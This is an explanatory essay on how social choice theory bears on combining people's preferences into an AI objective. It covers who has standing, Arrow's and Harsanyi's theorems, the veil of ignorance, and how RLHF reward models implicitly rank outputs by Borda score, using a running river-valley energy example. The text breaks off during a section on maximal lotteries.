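# Combining preferences into one objective for AI when it is uncertain who is affected

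## What has to be decided before preferences can be combined

Preference aggregation combines many individuals' preferences into one ranking, choice or objective. A procedure for doing this is called an aggregation rule. Examples include taking a majority vote and adding up what each person stands to gain or lose. Social choice theory, the field that studies such rules, goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785 and took its modern form with the economist Kenneth Arrow in 1951. This matters for AI because a system that acts for many people needs a single objective, and the people disagree. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) treats alignment, which means making an AI system act in line with what people want or value, as a social choice problem whenever the system's decisions affect more than one person. Social choice theory usually starts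 from a fixed set of voters, but advanced AI systems may also affect people not yet born, people who will exist only if the AI acts in a certain way, and other AI systems. No list of voters exists for these parties.

Suppose a regional government asks an AI system to recommend an energy plan for a river valley. The government could keep an old coal plant running, put wind turbines along the ridge, or dam the river. The dam would stand for a century or more. It would flood the lower valley, and the government would build a new town on the plateau above, with houses for the displaced villagers and room for settlers drawn by cheap power. The decision affects the valley's current residents, the people downstream who drink from the river, the descendants of both, and the children who will be born in the new town if it is built. It may also affect the AI systems that would run the grid, if such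 systems have interests at all. The affected population is everyone with interests at stake in the decision, whether or not they exist yet or can be identified. Even the current residents would disagree about the dam. Before an AI can combine preferences, somebody has to decide whose preferences count and how to find out what they are.

### Standing, measurement and aggregation

Seth Baum's *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) divides the design of an AI that follows society's views into three decisions. One is about standing, which individuals have if their preferences or welfare enter the aggregation. In Baum's example, a self-driving car that learns how fast to drive from its passengers gives standing to them but not to the other people who live with its pollution. A study Baum cites found that energy efficiency per mile varied by 13 per cent depending on how programmers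 set up the car, which adds up to an enormous amount of energy across the world's cars. In the valley, an AI that learns only from the residents' answers gives no standing to anyone downstream.

Measurement means choosing how to find out what those individuals think. Votes, purchases, surveys, observed behaviour and brain scans can give different answers to the same question. Baum points to a review of 41 studies of time preference, which is how much people value a gain now over the same gain later. The studies found yearly discount rates from minus 6 per cent to infinity. Some of the spread arises because the studies asked about different things, such as money or health, but Baum attributes much of it to method. For a dam that lasts a century, the decision depends almost entirely on the rate. A benefit a hundred years away counts for less than a hundredth of the same benefit today at a yearly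 rate of 5 per cent, and for nearly 500 times the benefit today at minus 6 per cent.

The remaining decision is aggregation, which means choosing a rule to combine the measured views. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters and three options in which three well-known voting methods pick three different winners from the same ballots. The methods use different features of the ballots, so a designer needs a reason to choose one of them. Developers who train language models on people's comparisons of outputs (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF) also make this choice because, as *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out, fitting one score to conflicting judgments is already a form of aggregation.

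The decisions depend on one another. For example, how much it matters to give AI systems standing depends on whether the aggregation rule counts every copy of a system separately.

### Why designers cannot leave these decisions to the AI

Designers may turn to social choice to avoid making moral decisions for other people. Baum attributes this to fairness, since people should have a say in decisions that affect them, and to designers' reluctance to work through ethical questions themselves. Both motives also make it tempting to let the AI work out standing, measurement and aggregation by finding out what society thinks about them.

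Baum objects that finding this out already requires a procedure. The AI must choose whom to consult, which fixes standing, how to consult them, which fixes measurement, and how to reduce their answers to one, which fixes aggregation. In the United States, women first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them. The AI in the valley could likewise ask the residents whether people downstream should have a say, but then the residents alone would decide that question.

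Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, made the same point with a harsher case, in which somebody kills everyone who holds rival moral views. An AI system that follows the aggregate values of everyone alive would then find that society agrees with the killer, and those values need not count against the killing. Any standard that reliably condemns it has to come from outside the aggregation. Baum uses another scholar's term, the "democratic imposition problem", for the general difficulty that a procedure may draw its legitimacy from the people it consults, but somebody had to impose the procedure first.

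An AI system that learns from people combines their preferences by some rule, even if its designers never choose one. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from the Twitter users who wrote to it, so the people who wrote most often had the most influence, though Baum sees no sign that its designers had any theory of social choice in mind. Tay was soon producing obscenities that many other people did not want.

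Kevin Baum (not Seth Baum) and Slavkovik reached a similar conclusion in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (2025). They argue that a designer who replaces explicit moral theory with the aggregation of human preferences still makes moral choices, but makes them within the aggregation procedure, where outsiders often cannot easily see them.

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) offered an answer to this objection before it was raised. The paper proposed that an advanced AI do what humanity would want if people knew more and had reflected longer. Under this plan, usually called CEV, the programmers write only an initial procedure, which works out what procedure humanity would prefer and may then rewrite itself or be replaced. On this view, a mistake in the initial procedure about who has standing could be corrected later.

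Yudkowsky grants the premise of Baum's argument, that the programmers choose the starting point: "One cannot bootstrap from a vacuum." He leaves open how much that choice matters. Different reasonable starting points might all lead to the same final procedure, or to different ones, each endorsed by its own standards. If they converge, Baum's argument is sound but has little practical importance. Nobody has shown that they do, and there is a particular reason to doubt it when the choice concerns standing. Baum discusses posthumans, the successors that people might become through technological enhancement. Suppose they have no standing at the start and humanity prefers to stay as it is, which is plausible given a poll in which most Americans opposed a range of enhancements. Then posthumans may never exist, in which case none would be there to object when the procedure is revised.

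Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of CEV, defends starting with living humans only. If living humans would, on reflection, want to include animals or the dead, the procedure can add them later, whereas including them from the start could make an error permanent. This argument has some weight, but starting with living humans makes whether everyone else counts depend on the goodwill of living humans, which is already one of several possible answers to the question of standing. *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning* (2023) offers a rival version of CEV that directly takes account of all sentient beings, including possible future digital minds.

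Designers would still have to decide whose welfare counts if they gave up on social choice and programmed in a moral theory of their own. A utilitarian AI that maximises welfare, for example, must either count future generations or leave them out. Baum thinks this decision can matter more than whether the AI follows society's views or its designers'.

### Welfare, preferences and moral judgments

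Designers have to choose what to measure as well as how to measure it. Consider one resident of the valley, a woman of seventy with weak lungs. Her welfare, meaning how well her life goes for her, would be highest under the dam, which would move her to a warm house on the plateau, out of the smoke and near a hospital. But she prefers the coal plant and would vote for it, because she wants to stay in her own kitchen with the heating she knows. She also judges the turbines to be the morally right choice, because she thinks the people alive today have no right to flood farmland that later generations may need. Many people vote for one thing while believing that another would be right. An AI will count her for the dam if it adds up welfare, for the coal plant if it adds up preferences, and for the turbines if it adds up moral judgments.

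*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) draws related distinctions between kinds of preferences. Welfare preferences concern only how an outcome affects the person who holds them. All-things-considered preferences take in everything that person cares about, including other people and moral principles. Elicited preferences are whatever a developer collects by asking questions, and they need not match either of the others. In the paper's example, a developer asks users whether they would personally enjoy a language model that can write copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. Counting every answer equally is reasonable if the aim is to serve the users' immediate welfare, but much less reasonable if the aim is to learn whether such a model would be good overall, since the users weren't asked about that.

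A designer who infers preferences from what people do still has to make value judgments. Baum describes an environmentalist who drives fast. A car that learns from her driving will drive fast, while one that learns from a questionnaire about how she ought to drive will save energy. Both methods are technically easy, and a designer could claim that either finds her true view. Choosing between them means favouring either speed or lower pollution, the kind of question that social choice was supposed to settle without the designer.

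*Justice After Identity* (2026) treats preferences as evidence relevant to alignment but denies that they are its final standard. That seems right for the woman in the valley, whose vote for the coal plant is good evidence of what she wants but poor evidence of what would be good for her. The paper does not say which of the two an AI should serve. An AI that overrides her vote to protect her lungs is paternalistic, while one that follows it may shorten her life.

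The choice of input also affects how many times an interest is counted. Moral judgments usually take other people's interests into account. If the AI counts the woman's judgment in favour of later generations and also gives those generations standing of their own, it counts their interest in the farmland twice. Double counting is less of a problem with welfare, because a person's welfare concerns only their own life.

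The kind of input also affects who can take part. A newborn has welfare but no moral judgments, so if moral judgments are the only input, a designer can grant the newborn standing and still have nothing to enter for the child. A cow cannot state its preferences in a questionnaire. Conitzer and colleagues note that small children and animals might need dedicated representatives. Such a representative, or proxy, is a person, institution or model that states preferences on behalf of someone who cannot.

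### Five gaps in what anyone knows about the population

Designers who have settled all of this may still lack information that their rule requires. They may lack different kinds of information, and obtaining one kind may not help with the others.

The affected population may have a fixed membership that nobody can list. For example, everyone who drinks from the river today is affected, but no register names them all.

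In other cases there is no correct list of affected people until somebody has chosen, because the choice changes how many people there will be. If the government builds the dam, children will grow up in the new town, but if it puts up turbines instead, many of those children will never be born. They are possible people, meaning they exist in some outcomes and not in others.

Whether people will exist may also depend on chance. Even if the dam is built, the new town may have a second generation only if enough rain falls to fill the reservoir. When the government chooses a plan, it can know at most the probability that these people will exist.

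It may also be unclear who or what counts morally. The AI systems that would run the valley's grid might be moral patients, beings whose interests matter for their own sake, or they might have no interests at all. Baum and Slavkovik distinguish descriptive uncertainty, which comes from missing information about the world, from moral uncertainty, where there is no agreement or clear guidance on which principles or values should govern. Doubt about moral status can involve both, since engineers may not know what goes on inside a system, and philosophers who knew all of it might still disagree about whether the system counts.

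Finally, someone's preferences may be unknown even when they are certain to exist and to count. People will live in the region in a hundred years under any of the three plans, but no one can say today whether they will care more about cheap power or about the farmland. Baum points out that they cannot be surveyed, observed or scanned because they do not exist yet.

Several of these gaps can apply to the same person. A child of the new town's second generation will be born only if the government builds the dam and the rains come, and nobody can now ask that child what the people of the valley should have done.

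## Combining the preferences of a known group

Preferences are hard to combine even without these gaps. Suppose the valley has three residents, only they have standing, and each has honestly ranked the three plans. The first ranks the coal plant first, then the turbines, then the dam. The second ranks the turbines first, then the dam, then coal. The third ranks the dam first, then coal, then the turbines. An AI that compares the plans two at a time by majority vote will find that coal beats the turbines, the turbines beat the dam, and the dam beats coal, each by two votes to one. Whichever plan it recommends, two of the three residents will prefer the same alternative. Condorcet discovered such cycles, which now bear his name.

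### Arrow's theorem

Condorcet and his successors took particular voting methods and studied their faults. Arrow instead listed properties that an aggregation rule ought to have and asked which rules have them all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) sets out his framework, which starts from a fixed set of options and a fixed, finite list of people, and gives five conditions:

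- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every combination of rankings that the people might have. Three people and three options already allow 2,197 combinations, counting ties.
- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers one option to another, so does the social ranking.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no person whose strict preferences always become the social ones.
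- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the social ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all five conditions when there are more than two options. Majority voting violates the second condition because it can produce cycles. The Borda count, which awards points for each place in a voter's ranking, violates the last. In the encyclopedia's example, three voters rank four candidates, and B beats A by 11 points to 10. One voter, who prefers A to B, then moves B from second place to last. B drops to 9 points and A wins, although every voter still ranks A and B in the same order as before.

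Many critics of the theorem blame the independence condition. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, borrow an example about five kindergarten children. Four of them prefer option X, which gives them 1,001 toys each, to option Y, which gives them 1,000. The fifth child has a fatal illness and will be cured only under Y. Anyone who knew this would choose Y, but a rule that uses only the children's rankings of X and Y has no information beyond four votes for X and one for Y.

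Arrow deliberately excluded strength of preference because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. The economist Amartya Sen later extended the framework to include numerical utilities and found that Arrow was partly right, because the impossibility remains if each person's utility is measured on a separate scale. Suppose one resident gains 3 units from coal and another gains 2 from the turbines. Coal wins if the AI adds these up, but if it measures the second resident in units half the size, her gain becomes 4 and the turbines win. The numbers help only if a unit means the same for both residents. The AI can then rank the plans by their totals, which cannot form a cycle.

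Comparisons between people matter even without such units. Voters could grade each option as good, acceptable or poor, and the AI could rank options by their median grade. This rule meets all five of Arrow's conditions when they are restated for grades. But if people set very different thresholds for calling something good, their grades carry no more information than their rankings, and an impossibility result similar to Arrow's applies.

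### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi gave an argument for adding utilities. He measured strength of preference through gambles. Suppose a resident likes the turbines best and coal least, and finds the dam exactly as good as a lottery with a 70 per cent chance of the turbines and a 30 per cent chance of coal. If the turbines score 1 and coal scores 0, the dam scores 0.7. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had shown in the 1940s that anyone whose preferences among lotteries are consistent in certain ways has a utility function of this kind. Such a person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility, which is the average of the possible utilities, weighted by probability. The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary, as they are for temperature.

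Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states the theorem for a fixed, finite population. It has three premises. Each person's ranking of lotteries satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory. The social ranking satisfies them too. Finally, if nobody finds lottery A worse than lottery B, then A is at least as good socially, and if somebody also finds A better, then A is socially better. It follows that the social value W of an outcome x is a weighted sum of the utilities of the n people, with a positive weight for each:

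W(x) = a₁u₁(x) + a₂u₂(x) + … + aₙuₙ(x)

Suppose the group has two people. Option P gives the first person a utility of 1 and the second 0, option Q does the reverse, and option R gives each of them 0.5. A coin toss between P and Q also gives each person an expected utility of 0.5, so both are indifferent between the toss and R. The social ranking must then place the toss and R level, which puts the value of R exactly halfway between the values of P and Q, with no bonus for R being more equal.

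*Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, an online forum post, points out that an AI that maximises expected utility but combines preferences in some way other than a sum can make choices that are worse for everyone. Suppose the AI scores each outcome by the utility of whoever is worst off, and R now gives each person only 0.4. P and Q both score 0, so the coin toss between them also scores 0, and the AI picks R even though both people would prefer the toss.

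Later authors have weakened the premises. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2020) derived a similar result without assuming expected utility theory, for cases where the same people exist in every outcome. Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, allowed for people who are unsure of their own tastes and cannot compare some options. Each person then has a set of utility functions instead of one, but the social ranking is still based on weighted sums of these functions.

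Disagreement about facts is a more serious problem. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, stress that Harsanyi's theorem assumes shared probabilities and does not extend well to people who hold different beliefs. Brandl (2020), in *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism*, gives an example whose numbers can be applied to the valley. One villager wants a lake and is 90 per cent sure that the reservoir will fill. Another wants the pasture that a dry reservoir would leave, and is 90 per cent sure that it will stay dry. Each therefore gives the dam an expected utility of 0.9. If the turbines are worth 0.9 to the first villager and 0.8 to the second, the first is indifferent and the second prefers the dam. Yet both would prefer the turbines if they agreed on any chance of a full reservoir between 20 and 90 per cent. An AI that chose the dam because neither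 villager objected would be relying on two beliefs that cannot both be right. Brandl's own rule averages people's beliefs before adding up their utilities, and here it picks the turbines.

### Objections from Diamond and Sen

In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (1967), a short comment on Harsanyi's paper, the economist Peter Diamond argued against the premise that the social ranking should obey expected utility theory. Suppose the government has one house left on the plateau, and two families need it equally. Giving it to either family is equally good, so by Harsanyi's premises a coin toss is no better than handing it to the first family. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives both families a chance.

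In a 1975 reply to his critics, Harsanyi argued that welfare economists have no "special exemption from Bayesian rationality". Most people would still toss the coin, and a designer who agrees with them needs a rule based on both people's chances and their results. Such a rule is hard to design because equality of chances and equality of results can conflict, as Mongin and Pivato show. Even the coin toss, which gives both families the same chance, leaves one without a house.

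Sen accepted the mathematics but questioned whether it had anything to do with welfare. Suppose a farmer finds a steady income of 30,000 exactly as good as a coin toss between 10,000 and 100,000. On Harsanyi's scale, the value of the steady income is halfway between the values of the other two. But she may dislike gambling and accept a low steady income to avoid it, in which case her welfare at 30,000 may be much closer to her welfare at 10,000. If so, the sum of Harsanyi's numbers does not measure total welfare.

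In the exchange that Greaves quotes, Harsanyi replied that Sen would have society act exactly as a utilitarian would while refusing to use the word, which he called an "elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". This does not answer Sen's objection, which was about what the numbers measure. Greaves instead defends Harsanyi by arguing that earlier utilitarians had no settled way of saying that one improvement in welfare was twice as large as another, so there was no exact quantity for him to get wrong. On this view, choices among gambles were a reasonable way to make the idea of welfare precise.

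Hosoya (2023), in *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories*, gives some support to Sen's side. He compares Harsanyi's utilities with a kind that directly measures how large an improvement is for a person. A separate theorem leads to weighted sums of these direct measures. Hosoya proves that if both theorems hold in the same society, under fairly mild further conditions, the two kinds of utility must be identical. Since attitudes to risk and the size of an improvement seem to be different, he concludes that one of Harsanyi's premises is much stronger than it looks.

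The dispute has practical effects for an AI, because a system that infers utilities from the risks people take will give different advice from one that estimates how much better off each plan would make them, even if both then add up the results.

### Choosing the weights

Harsanyi's theorem also leaves the weights open. Every premise would still hold if one resident had a weight of 1,000,000 and everyone else had a weight of 1. Relative utilitarianism fixes the weights by putting everyone on the same scale. The AI scores each person's worst option 0 and best option 1, scores the rest in between according to that person's preferences among lotteries, and adds up the scores. According to Brandl, Dhillon and Mertens showed in 1999 that this is the only rule satisfying a set of axioms that are roughly weaker versions of Arrow's.

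The designer still has to choose which options the scale covers. Peitler and Schlag prove one theorem for a scale that covers only the menu, meaning the options actually available, and another for a scale that covers everything possible in the setting, including options that nobody can choose at the moment. Using only the menu lets the AI ignore what people think of unavailable options, but the ranking of two options may change when a third joins or leaves the menu. Using the wider set avoids this, but the AI then needs to know what people think of unavailable options.

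The menu version can go badly wrong. With only two options, everyone who is not indifferent scores one of them 1 and the other 0, so the rule becomes a majority vote and the sick child dies. Adding a third option can also reverse the result, even if it is nobody's first choice. Suppose one resident prefers coal to the turbines and two slightly prefer the turbines. The turbines win by 2 to 1. The government then adds a dam that would ruin those two residents and that the first resident likes exactly as much as the turbines. The two residents now score the dam 0 and coal 0.9, so coal wins by 2.8 to 2.

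The wider scale favours curing the fifth child, because on a scale that includes each child's own death, a thousand toys are worth almost as much as a thousand and one, while the cure is worth almost a full point. Peitler and Schlag also apply this approach to a monopolist who sells to students at 20 dollars and to adults at 35, and would charge everyone 30 dollars if the law required a single price. They measure each group's benefit by consumer surplus, the amount that buyers would have been willing to pay beyond the price. The single price raises the total from 71,250 to 82,500 dollars, so adding up dollars favours it. But on a scale where 1 means buying at cost, students fall from 0.25 to about 0.06 while adults rise from 0.25 to about 0.33. Separate prices then score higher if the groups are equally large, but the single price scores higher if students make up less than about 29 per cent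 of the buyers.

### The veil of ignorance

Harsanyi sketched another argument for the sum in 1953. He imagined an observer who must choose between social arrangements without knowing which member of society she will be. She has an equal chance of being each of the n people, with that person's tastes as well as their circumstances. If she maximises expected utility, she will choose the arrangement with the highest average utility. For a fixed group, the average and the sum give the same ranking.

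John Rawls reached a different conclusion in 1971 using what he called the veil of ignorance. *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases* describes the parties behind it as not knowing their own or anyone else's social status, race, gender, assets or abilities. Rawls denied that they should therefore assign equal probabilities to ending up in each position. He expected them to choose by maximin, picking the arrangement whose worst position is best. Maximin was only part of his theory of justice. In the wording that *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* quotes, equal basic liberties come first, and inequalities must then work "to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged".

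Mongin and Pivato raise three objections to Harsanyi's version. An observer who gives up all her own preferences seems to give up her identity too, so it becomes unclear who is judging. She may also be unable to imagine other lives well enough, as when Alice tries to take on Cleopatra's preferences. And if the observer may choose her own probabilities instead of equal ones, different observers will reach different rules, and there is no argument for selecting one of them.

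In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues at DeepMind (2023) tested which principle people choose for an AI assistant behind a veil of ignorance. They recruited 2,508 people for five online studies and kept 2,101 after comprehension tests. Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees for a cash bonus. The other three members were computer programs, though in most of the studies participants believed they were human. The four members' fields ranged from sparse to dense. The assistant could either help the worst-placed members or collect as many trees as possible by helping those with the densest fields. Some participants chose the assistant's principle before they learned which field was theirs, and the rest chose afterwards.

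The veil made people more likely to choose the principle of helping the worst off. The odds of choosing it were 9.3 times as high behind the veil in the first study, and 2.6, 2.2 and 4.5 times as high in the next three. The effect held in the fourth study even though participants knew they were playing with bots. It disappeared in the fifth, where the researchers replaced the descriptions of the principles with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B".

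Afterwards the researchers moved participants to new fields and asked whether they would choose the same principle again. In the second study, among participants who had chosen to help the worst off and would now have gained by switching, 66 per cent of those who had chosen behind the veil kept their principle, compared with 30 per cent of those who had known their field. Among participants who had chosen the largest harvest and would now have gained by switching, the figures were 29 and 33 per cent.

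Weidinger and colleagues present their results as support for several of Rawls's predictions, but the results do not settle his dispute with Harsanyi. In both men's thought experiments, the chooser is self-interested and only her ignorance makes her impartial. Most participants did not reason that way. In the first study, whether they mentioned fairness explained 51 per cent of the variation in choices behind the veil, while their attitude to risk explained 6.5 per cent. Participants also had only two principles to choose from and a harvest bonus of at most £1.50 at stake. They knew the group had exactly four members, so the veil hid their position but not the number of positions.

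### Sums, products and minimums compared

Besides the sum and the minimum, a designer could use the product of people's utilities. The product penalises low utilities more heavily than the sum does, and it is zero if anyone's utility is zero. Suppose policy A gives three people utilities of 9, 9 and 2, while policy B gives each of them 6. The table shows what happens to the comparison if someone is missing from the list.

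| Group | Sum (A to B) | Product (A to B) | Minimum (A to B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three people | 20 to 18 | 162 to 216 | 2 to 6 |
| Plus one person with 3 under A and 0 under B | 23 to 18 | 486 to 0 | 2 to 0 |
| The original three plus three people with 5 under A and 6 under B | 35 to 36 | 20,250 to 46,656 | 2 to 6 |

For the original group, the sum is higher for A, while the product and the minimum are higher for B. Adding just one overlooked person who would get nothing under B makes the product and the minimum higher for A too, and widens A's lead in the sum. In the last row, the sum is higher for B, even though each newcomer gains only one unit from B. Two such newcomers would make the sums equal, and any larger number makes B's sum higher.

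The rules also depend on different features of the scale. If the AI measures the third person in units half the size, that person's scores double to 4 and 12. The sum then favours B, by 24 to 22, and the product still favours B because both products double. If the AI instead adds 10 to every score, the sum and the minimum still favour the same options, but the product switches to A, by 4,332 to 4,096. A designer who uses the product has to decide what counts as zero for each person, while one who uses the minimum has to be able to say who is worse off than whom.

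To use the sum, the AI needs to know how many members gain or lose and the average size of their gains and losses. Missing one person with a small stake rarely matters, but missing thousands of them can. To use the minimum, the AI has to find the worst-off person under each policy, and it can be sure it has done so only if nobody worse off is missing. If a valley of 1,000 people has one worst-off person, a random sample of 100 would miss that person nine times out of ten. The product has the same weakness when somebody's utility may be close to zero.

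Relative utilitarianism also requires knowing everyone's best and worst options and the number of people, since each person adds at most one point to an option's score. Harsanyi's observer needs to know only what share of a fixed group is in each position, because doubling the number of people in every position would leave her choice unchanged. Majority voting requires the number of people on each side of every comparison, but not how strongly they hold their preferences. A single person can still change the result. If the valley had a fourth resident with the same ranking as the first, the dam would only tie with coal, and no plan would beat coal any more.

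## What training on human comparisons combines

Majority voting, relative utilitarianism and Harsanyi's sum all start from what each person thinks of every option. A developer who trains a language model usually has much less information, often a single comparison per person with no record of who made it. The standard way to turn such comparisons into an objective is RLHF, which dates from 2017. Its early users assumed that people broadly agree about what makes a good answer, and treated disagreement as random error. More recent work treats the comparisons as votes. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) describes the loss function, the formula whose value training tries to minimise, as the rule that combines these votes.

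### From comparisons to a trained model

Suppose the valley's government trains a chatbot to answer residents' questions about energy, and many residents ask what the valley should build. The developer starts from a base model that already writes fluent text. Some of the model's answers recommend the coal plant, some the turbines and some the dam.

Annotators are people paid or invited to choose which of two outputs they prefer. With enough comparisons, the developer learns what share of annotators prefer output y to output z, written P(y ≻ z).

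The developer then trains a reward model, which gives each output a score r. Training usually relies on the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, in which only the gap between two scores matters:

P(y ≻ z) = σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

When two outputs have equal scores, annotators split evenly between them. When the scores differ by 1, 73 per cent of annotators choose the output with the higher score, and when they differ by 3, 95 per cent do. Each comparison adds log(1 + e^(−gap)) to the loss, where the gap is the winner's score minus the loser's. This amount is close to zero if the winner scores much higher than the loser and large if it scores much lower. Training adjusts the scores to minimise the total loss, which also makes the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible.

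The last step is policy optimisation, in which the developer trains the language model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The model's policy is the set of probabilities it gives to outputs, and a penalty keeps the new policy close to the base model's. In the ideal solution, an output's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(t × r), where r is the output's score and t is larger if the penalty is weaker. Direct preference optimisation (DPO, 2023) is a variant that skips the separate reward model, but Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, show that it is equivalent to RLHF in their idealised setting.

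### Why the reward model ranks outputs by Borda score

Suppose 60 per cent of annotators rank coal first, the turbines second and the dam third, while 40 per cent rank the turbines first, the dam second and coal third. Coal beats each of the other options by 60 to 40, but the reward model gives the turbines the highest score.

The reason lies in the Borda score, which here means the average share of annotators who prefer an output to a randomly chosen rival. Coal scores 0.6, the average of 0.6 and 0.6. The turbines score 0.7, the average of 0.4 against coal and 1 against the dam. The dam scores 0.2. (Comparing an output with itself would count as a tie and would not change the order.)

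Halpern and colleagues give a short proof that the reward model's ranking always matches the Borda ranking under two idealised conditions. The developer knows the true shares for every pair, and the score of each output can take any value. When the loss is at its minimum, a tiny change to one output's score cannot reduce it further. Calculus turns this into an equation for each output y, with averages taken over the outputs z that y might face:

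average of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average of P(y ≻ z)

The left side is the share of comparisons that the reward model predicts y will win, and the right side is y's Borda score. The left side increases with r(y), so an output with a higher reward must also have a higher Borda score.

In the example, the fitted scores put the turbines 0.31 above coal and 1.55 above the dam. These scores imply that 42 per cent of annotators prefer coal to the turbines and 78 per cent prefer coal to the dam. The true figure is 60 per cent in both cases, but the scores still satisfy the equation because it only requires the two predictions to average 60 per cent.

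Policy optimisation can turn a small gap in scores into a large difference in behaviour. Suppose the base model recommends coal and the turbines equally often. The trained model then recommends the turbines 1.4 times as often as coal when t is 1, and about 21 times as often when t is 10.

Ernst Zermelo published the equation in 1929 in a paper on tournament results, and Siththaranjan and colleagues restated the result for RLHF in 2023. In practice, the result means that RLHF favours outputs that many people find acceptable, such as the turbines, which nobody ranks last. Critics of the Borda rule object that it favours bland options over ones that people love or hate.

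Many developers also replace the annotators' split on each comparison with the majority's choice before training the reward model. This amounts to the Copeland rule, which ranks outputs by how many others they beat by majority vote, and it would put coal first. This apparent data cleaning can therefore change which plan the chatbot recommends.

### Near-duplicate outputs

The Borda score of an output depends on which other outputs it is compared with, and language models tend to produce the same answer in many wordings. Suppose the developer adds three rewordings of the turbines answer to the comparisons, and annotators split evenly between the different wordings. Coal still scores 0.6, because 60 per cent of annotators prefer it to each of the other outputs. The original turbines answer is preferred by 40 per cent against coal, 50 per cent against each rewording and 100 per cent against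 the dam. Its score therefore falls from 0.7 to 0.58, which puts coal first even though no annotator's preferences have changed.

Developers can merge exact copies, but near-copies are harder to handle. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang proposed in 2025. It gives less weight to outputs that have many close neighbours, so that four versions of the turbines answer together count about as much as one answer. The scores then stay stable when someone adds another near-copy, but the developer still has to decide how to measure closeness between texts. The remedy also does nothing about duplicated voters, which become possible once AI systems have standing.

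### When everyone agrees and the reward model does not

If all annotators prefer one output to another, the Borda ranking agrees with them. Real reward models can break even this rule because they calculate every score from the same parameters, so changing one output's score also changes others.

Suppose the reward model's only input is the length of an answer, and its score must rise or fall steadily with length. Every annotator likes a 200-word answer best, a 300-word answer second and a 100-word answer least. Annotators therefore prefer the longer answer in two of the three comparisons, including the one with the largest difference in length. The loss is lowest when longer answers score higher, so the 300-word answer scores above the 200-word answer that every annotator prefers.

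A better choice of inputs would solve this case but not the general problem. Halpern and colleagues report a 2024 theorem about reward models that score an output by adding up its weighted features. For a broad family of loss functions that includes Bradley-Terry, some set of outputs and annotators produces a score that contradicts a unanimous preference. Ge, Halpern and colleagues note in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) that RLHF can fail in this way even when the annotators' own utilities are weighted sums of the same features. Other researchers extended the theorem to richer reward models in 2026. These results show that such failures are possible but do not measure how often they happen in practice.

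### Why comparisons do not reveal total welfare

Even with perfect data and no limits on the score each output can receive, comparisons may not show which output is best for people on average. In the example with coal and the turbines, suppose annotators always choose what they prefer and utilities run from 0 to 1. The 60 per cent who favour coal might value it at 1 and the turbines at 0.9, while the other 40 per cent value the turbines at 1 and coal at 0. The turbines then have an average utility of 0.94 and coal has 0.6. If the majority instead values the turbines at only 0.1, the comparisons stay the same, but the turbines' average falls to 0.46 and coal is better.

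Some randomness in people's choices helps show how strongly they feel, because people who barely care choose almost at random while people who care a lot choose consistently. In the model Gölz and colleagues use, a person with utilities u(y) and u(z) chooses y with probability σ(β × (u(y) − u(z))). Someone who values y at 1 and z at 0 chooses z 27 per cent of the time when β is 1, and almost never when β is 10. As β grows, choices become more reliable but carry less information about how strongly people feel.

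This information is incomplete at any value of β. Suppose β is 10 and about 32 per cent of people value output A at 1 and all the other outputs at 0, while everyone else values A at 0 and each of the others at 0.1. Every comparison then splits 50 to 50, because the minority chooses A consistently while the majority chooses against it less consistently. A has an average utility of 0.32 and the others have about 0.07, but no method can identify A from only one comparison per person.

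Gölz and colleagues measure the damage by distortion, the worst-case ratio between the best average utility a policy could reach and the average utility that a method's policy does reach. A distortion of 2 means that the method may deliver only half the welfare that was possible. They prove that with one comparison per person, no method can guarantee a distortion below this value:

(β / 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

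### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

A different voting rule, the maximal lottery, achieves this best possible guarantee. It assigns each output a probability instead of choosing a single winner. The probabilities can be defined by a game in which two players each pick an output. The player whose output more annotators prefer gains points equal to the margin, and the other player loses the same number. A maximal lottery is a way of picking at random that gives a player an average score of at least zero, whatever the other player does.

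If one output beats every other by majority vote, the lottery picks it every time. With the 60 and 40 per cent groups, that output is coal. When the majorities form a cycle, as with the three residents who each ranked a different plan first, the lottery gives each plan a probability of one third. A chatbot could follow the lottery by varying its answers, but the government can build only one plan, so it would have to draw lots. Maximal lotteries ignore exact duplicates, but almost identical outputs can still change the probabilities.

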